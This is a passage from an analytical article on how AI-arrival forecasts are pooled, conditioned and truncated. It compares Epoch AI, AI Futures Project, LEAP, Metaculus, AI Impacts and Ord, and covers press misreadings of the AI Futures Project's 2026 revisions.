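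These repairs don't address "never", because a linear pool of gamma curves still eventually reaches 100%. In the fixed-years format, the median answers for every occupation were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with a median about 158 years away and a 90% date about 366 years away fits those three figures almost perfectly, but the figures are equally consistent with an 85% chance of "never".

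The method of combining forecasts has a larger effect than the choice of curve. The median across respondents reaches low probabilities later than the average does and high probabilities earlier, so it looks more confident. For occupations, this is because respondents are split, with many of their curves near 0% and many others near 100% by 2080 and 2100. The average falls in between, where there are few respondents, while the median can jump from near one extreme to near the other when a few people change their answers. AI Impacts prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

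### Two aggregates from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, which covers work up to early 2023, combines five models with a linear pool and gets a median of 2089. For five judgement-based forecasts, including those of Samotsvety and Metaculus, it uses the geometric mean of odds instead and gets a median of 2045.

Epoch AI justifies the linear pool by treating the models as rival sets of assumptions. It multiplies the chance that each model's assumptions are right by the chance of transformative AI by a given date if they are, then adds the results. This requires exactly one of the models to be right, which is doubtful when the list leaves out many possibilities. People's overall forecasts already weigh several models, so Epoch AI instead combines those forecasts as separate pieces of information.

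Eight staff members set the weights. On average, they gave half to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI. They gave 28% to Davidson's semi-informative priors and the rest to models based on the pace of past AI discoveries, on brain emulation and on the history of economic growth.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
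|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Economic growth | 16% | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Past discoveries | 3% | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Brain emulation | 3% | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Linear pool | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

With the same models and weights, a weighted median would fall between 2052 and 2064, while the weighted average of the models' medians would fall after 2100. The choice of weights also makes a large difference. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 14%, and another gave it 83%. Applied to the probabilities in the table, the first person's weights imply about a 33% chance by 2100, and the second's imply nearly 70%. Epoch AI warns that the combined dates are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method.

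The choice of pooling method matters less for the judgement-based forecasts because they agree more closely with each other. A linear pool of their published probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds both give 57% by 2050. By 2100, the linear pool gives 85% and the geometric mean of odds gives 88%.

The pooled models give a 54% chance of arrival by 2100, with a median of 2089. Conditioning on arrival by 2100 moves the median to 2050, when the pooled chance reaches 27%, half of 54%. It also raises the weight of biological anchors from 50% to 76% and lowers that of semi-informative priors from 28% to 11%. At early dates, the order of combining and conditioning has the opposite effect from the Ana and Ben example. Combining first gives about a 12% chance of arrival by 2030, and conditioning first gives about 17%. The result is earlier because conditioning first keeps the original weights,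 which give more weight to Davidson's semi-informative priors model, and nearly a third of that model's probability of arrival this century falls before 2030.

Epoch AI also reworked the eight Samotsvety forecasts from 2023 by fitting a curve to each and taking the geometric mean of odds. This gives a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, while Samotsvety's own averages were 31%, 63% and 81%. The reworked forecast reaches 90% in 2104, compared with 2164 for the six forecasters who gave a 90% date. The curves probably explain part of the difference at the late end, because they all eventually reach 100%, even for the two forecasters who doubted that AGI will ever arrive.

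### A mixture of three methods

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts combine three ways of estimating how capable AI has to be to count as an Automated Coder (AC). One extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author assigns weights to the methods, and the model produces a weighted mixture, or linear pool.

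The forecasters trust uplift most. A simplified forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AC arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in the spring of 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, so he made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. A linear pool can't add confidence in this way, because if three methods give identical distributions, their mixture is that same distribution, however independent the methods are. Dietrich and List's argument about private evidence supports an adjustment, but only a small one here, because the methods share most of a model and one person chose the inputs to all three. Lifland had also seen the simplified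 uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence in his case.

Looking at only part of the mixture also changes the weights. Suppose two methods have equal weight, and one gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 while the other gives it 20%. Three quarters of the simulations that reach AC by then come from the first method, so a takeoff speed calculated from those simulations mostly reflects the first method's assumptions.

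### Medians at LEAP and Metaculus

LEAP combines its panellists' answers about whether AGI will arrive before 2100 separately from their answers about when. A panellist who gives AGI a 5% chance therefore has as much influence on the 2050 median as one who gives it 99%. This method conditions each forecast on arrival before pooling, which suits a panel whose doubts are mainly about wars or politics. If the doubters mostly think AGI is technically out of reach, it would be better to pool the full distributions first and then condition. That would probably give an earlier date, because the doubters would have less influence and are also likely to expect a late arrival if AGI arrives at all.

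Metaculus has described its community prediction as based on the median of user forecasts, weighted by recency. The median limits the influence of a few people who put nearly all their probability on "never" or on next year. Recency weighting reduces an error that comes from combining forecasts made at different times. A forecast from three years ago may still have probability on dates that have since passed without the milestone, which pulls the combined result early. Conditioning each old forecast on the milestone not having arrived yet would remove this error.

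## Comparing published forecasts

Expert forecasts available in late 2026 include median dates for AGI of 2033, 2042 and 2050, and dates as early as 2027 for related milestones. The table below compares some of these forecasts. The April figures for the Automated Coder (AC) come from the AI Futures Project, and the Metaculus forecast comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The AI Impacts row covers only the question about every task.

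For forecasters who set no cut-off, the cut-off column gives the last date for which they state a probability, if any. "Not stated" means the forecaster gives no figure in words. The AI Futures Project also publishes charts of whole distributions, from which a reader could estimate some of the missing figures.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Statistic | Condition | Cut-off year | Probability left beyond it |
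|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AC | April 2026 | Median: mid-2028 | Unclear whether he allows for slowdowns | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lifland | AC | April 2026 | Median: mid-2030 | Unclear whether he allows for slowdowns | Not stated | Not stated |
| Halstead | AC | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | January 2035 | 20% |
| AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | More likely than not in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Under 50%, exact figures not stated |
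| LEAP experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | Median: 2050 | AGI before 2100 | 2099 | 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, as judged by the panel | April–May 2026 | Median: 2047 | AGI before 2100 | 2099 | 20% |
| Metaculus | AGI, by a four-part test | February 2026 | 50% by 2033 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Impacts | AI that can do every task | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science | None | Not asked |
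| Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | Median: 2038 | Not stated | About 2126 | 10% |

### Two forecasts cut at 2050

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published enough about the later dates in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts to show how truncating both at, for example, the end of 2050 would change each one.

Kokotajlo gave about a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, so his median conditional on AGI by 2050 is the date when his original forecast reaches 47%, half of 94%. His unconditional median was December 2030. In Ord's breakdown by presidential term, 28% of Kokotajlo's probability falls before late January 2029, which leaves 22 points for the 23 months up to the unconditional median, or nearly one point a month. The conditional median is three points lower on the original forecast, so it falls about three months earlier, in September 2030.

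The 6% conflicts with Ord's statement that Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for TED-AI falls after 2050, which would put at least 10% of the probability beyond the cut-off. Kokotajlo may have widened his forecast between the two versions, or the 6% may have been a rough figure (he introduced it with "say"). The discrepancy hardly matters for the median, which the cut would move by about five months if 10% lay after 2050.

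Lifland's forecast for AC had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile at the start of 2085. He gave no probability for 2050, so the effect of truncating the forecast there depends on how the probability is spread between those dates. If the cumulative probability rises linearly from the median to the 90th percentile, it grows by 0.76 percentage points a year and reaches 64% by the end of 2050. The median of the truncated forecast is the date when the original forecast reaches half of that, or 32%, which is spring 2030 if the probability also rises linearly between the 10th percentile and the median.

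The straight line probably puts too much probability on distant dates, since it spreads arrivals evenly over half a century. A smoother alternative is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This curve passes through all three of Lifland's quantiles if the wait starts at the end of 2025 and the spread is wider above the median than below it.

| Forecast | Arrival by the end of 2050 | Median, all cases | Median, given arrival by 2050 | Shift |
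|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 94% | December 2030 | September 2030 | 3 months |
| Lifland, AC, straight lines | 64% | mid-2032 | spring 2030 | 2.2 years |
| Lifland, AC, lognormal curve | 78% | mid-2032 | autumn 2030 | 1.8 years |

The two interpolations give probabilities of AC by 2050 that differ by 14 percentage points, but their conditional medians are within six months of each other. In both, truncation moves Lifland's 90th percentile from 2085 to 2042.

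Lifland set his median later than the simulation's late 2030 mainly because the model might contain mistakes or omit data shortages. Truncating his adjusted forecast at 2050 brings the median back to 2030. Publishing only the truncated date would remove his allowance for error without telling readers.

### Later revisions

In April 2026, both forecasters moved their medians for AC earlier, to the dates in the first table. Kokotajlo's had been late 2029. The AI Futures Project gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, though he had stated mid-2032 in December. One reason for the changes was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought AC would require from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, which would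 put Kokotajlo's near mid-2029 and Lifland's near mid-2033.

Lifland's April median for AC is almost the same as his December median truncated at 2050. A reader who had seen only the truncated December figure would conclude that his forecast hadn't changed, although it had moved by well over a year.

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo moved the model's date for AC one month earlier because the *AI 2027* scenario, adjusted for the actual pace of progress, pointed to mid-2027. Halstead gave a 60% chance of AC by January 2030 and left 20% for dates after January 2035. Excluding that 20% would have raised his 60% to 75%.

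The AI Futures Project called its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title overstates the forecast, which gives a Superhuman AI Researcher only a better-than-even chance of arriving in 2027. That milestone is also more demanding than AC, so the difference between the April and November dates understates how much the forecasters changed their views.

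### Cut, milestone or belief

Two forecasts can differ because they exclude different cases, because they are about different milestones, or because the forecasters disagree. Comparing one person's dates for two milestones helps isolate the effect of the milestone. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI (by which the project means TED-AI) was January 2035, about two and a half years later than the median he gave for AC in December. For Kokotajlo, the difference was about one year. Confusing these two milestones can therefore make two forecasters seem to disagree by a year or two more than they do.

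When two people forecast the same milestone, their dates can differ because they truncate differently or because they disagree. Before the April revision, Kokotajlo and Lifland were more than two and a half years apart on AC. If both forecasts had been truncated at 2050, they would have been about one year apart. Kokotajlo's date would have moved by only a few months, because he can't have put much more than 6% on AC arriving after 2050. This limit follows from the project's definition of AGI, since any AI that meets it can also do the coding. More than half of the difference between the two medians therefore comes from how likely each forecaster thinks a very long wait is. Truncating both forecasts at the same year hides that real disagreement.

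Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project that the largest part of the remaining difference between his forecast and Kokotajlo's was probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents is leading to AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower. They disagree about takeoff because they have different estimates of how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 on the model's scale, and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only that input in Kokotajlo's version to Lifland's value lengthens the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

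A cut-off can also make two forecasts look closer than they are if it applies to only one of them. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is about 19 years after Kokotajlo's January median for AGI. When all cases are counted, the LEAP median is 2057 or 2058, which widens the gap to about 27 years. The forecasts are also for different milestones, but that probably explains no more than a few of those years.

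Truncation changes Ord's forecast much more than Kokotajlo's. Truncating Ord's forecast at 2050 moves its median from 2038 to 2033 or 2034, depending on the interpolation. The two forecasters' medians would then be two to four years apart instead of seven.

The AI Impacts date is the hardest to compare with the others. The survey's milestone, machines that can do every task, is more demanding than LEAP's AGI, which excludes jobs that are mainly physical. The surveyed researchers also answered more than a year before the LEAP panel, yet their date is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts' date. Framing effects could explain this, since the choice between two question formats moved the 2023 survey's date by 17 years. The two dates are therefore very weak evidence about whether one group expects faster progress than the other.

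80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's test for AGI too strict in one way, because it includes general robotic skills, and too lenient in another, because it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. AI could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus forecasters' dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moved two years later. If the forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, a year without it would account for one of those two years.

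80,000 Hours compares groups of forecasters by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving, rather than by their medians. This reduces the effect of cut-offs, though 80,000 Hours doesn't give that as a reason. Counting all cases moves LEAP's 25% date by only about three years, from 2039 to 2042. Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI reaches 25% in late 2028, about 14 years before the LEAP experts' date. That is roughly half the gap between their medians.

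### The headlines of January 2026

When the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. The group replied in January that the articles contained substantial errors, which it sorted into three kinds. According to the AI Futures Project:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
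- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median parameters. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers implied that the date shown by default on the model's website was Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's parameters.

Because the mode of a timeline forecast usually comes before its median, comparing an old mode with a new median shows a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Comparing modes with modes or medians with medians gives smaller changes than the seven years between 2027 and 2034, the year that appeared in some reports.

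| Figure | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Model at Lifland's median parameters, SC | January 2027 or September 2028 | December 2031 | 3.25 to 5 years |

The earlier model has two dates because its result depended on whether task length was growing faster than exponentially. The forecasters moved their forecasts later, and the papers were right about the direction of the change.

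Labeling the statistic didn't prevent confusion in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's article. The report correctly describes 2027 as the group's "most likely" estimate and adds that some members expected later dates. It then compares that year with the early 2030s for autonomous coding and gives 2034 for superintelligence, without explaining that the new dates are a different statistic.

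The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. In a comment on the correction, the AI Futures Project said it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, denying that its article was wrong.

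Setting the scenario in 2027 made a misreading likely. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication. Rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another of the scenario's authors has defended using a most likely year, as long as it lies roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it.

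A step-by-step scenario also tends to reach its milestones early, because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. A critic of *AI 2027* objected that the public will not take this into account and will dismiss the forecasters if 2027 passes uneventfully.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), an article on a small news site, repeated in October the already corrected claim that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. He had actually moved it later by about two and a half years, and had then brought it forward again in April.

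### One number or a broad distribution

Ord thinks the problem is giving any single number. In the version of Kokotajlo's TED-AI forecast that Ord discusses, the probability peaks in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, which was four years away at the time, and Ord expects almost everyone to hear "four years" as "between three and five". That hides a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. He suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole forecast would summarise it as having "no idea when it will happen". He admits that this undersells the forecast but considers it a better summary than "four years".

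Ord also argues for broad distributions because experts disagree. Someone who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Ord thinks an average of three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable starting point. All three had answered the same question, about AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, so the breadth of the average would reflect uncertainty about one milestone. Averaging the rows of the table above would also produce a broad distribution, but partly because their definitions differ.

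Ord uses his own forecast to decide whether to write another book. He estimates that the book would need about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If he planned only around 2038, he would ignore the chance that the book comes out too late, and if he planned around the earliest plausible date, he would rule the book out.

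One critic accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival, because it is riskier and because a world that still resembles the present is easier to plan for. Ord agrees that governments should prepare more for early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. Zvi, whose dates are much earlier than Ord's, also wants plans to cover both cases. He rejects plans that assume AI won't transform the world in 2027 and plans that have no fallback if it doesn't.

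Readers who liked Ord's argument doubted they could use it in conversation. One said that explaining a distribution to most friends would take an hour, and that people already found "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Another suggested giving quartiles, as American universities do for admitted students' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people even further.

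Ord suggested telling such audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 30%. His own forecast fits into one sentence with numbers: a 1 in 5 chance within five years, even odds by 2038, and a 1 in 10 chance that it takes more than a century. A listener who remembers only one of those figures would still know that it is a probability, which they couldn't tell from "2038" alone.

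### What a forecast has to state

A reader needs the following information to recover an unconditional forecast from a published date. Each item is missing from at least one row of the first table.

- The probability of arrival by the cut-off year. LEAP gives it, but the Metaculus row has neither a cut-off nor a probability beyond one, so a reader can't tell whether 2033 counts every case.
- The probability that any other condition holds, and the forecast if it fails. Halstead's row gives dates for the fastest feasible progress, without saying how likely that is or when AC would arrive after a slowdown.
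- An exact probability for a stated date. The November row has only "more likely than not in 2027", which could mean 51% or 90%.
- At least one other quantile on each side of the median. The April rows for Kokotajlo and Lifland give a median alone, and without knowing how thinly the probability is spread around it, nobody can work out how many years a cut would move it.
- The probability of "never", separate from late arrival. Ord's last 10% covers both, and AI Impacts doesn't ask about "never" and fits curves that rule it out.
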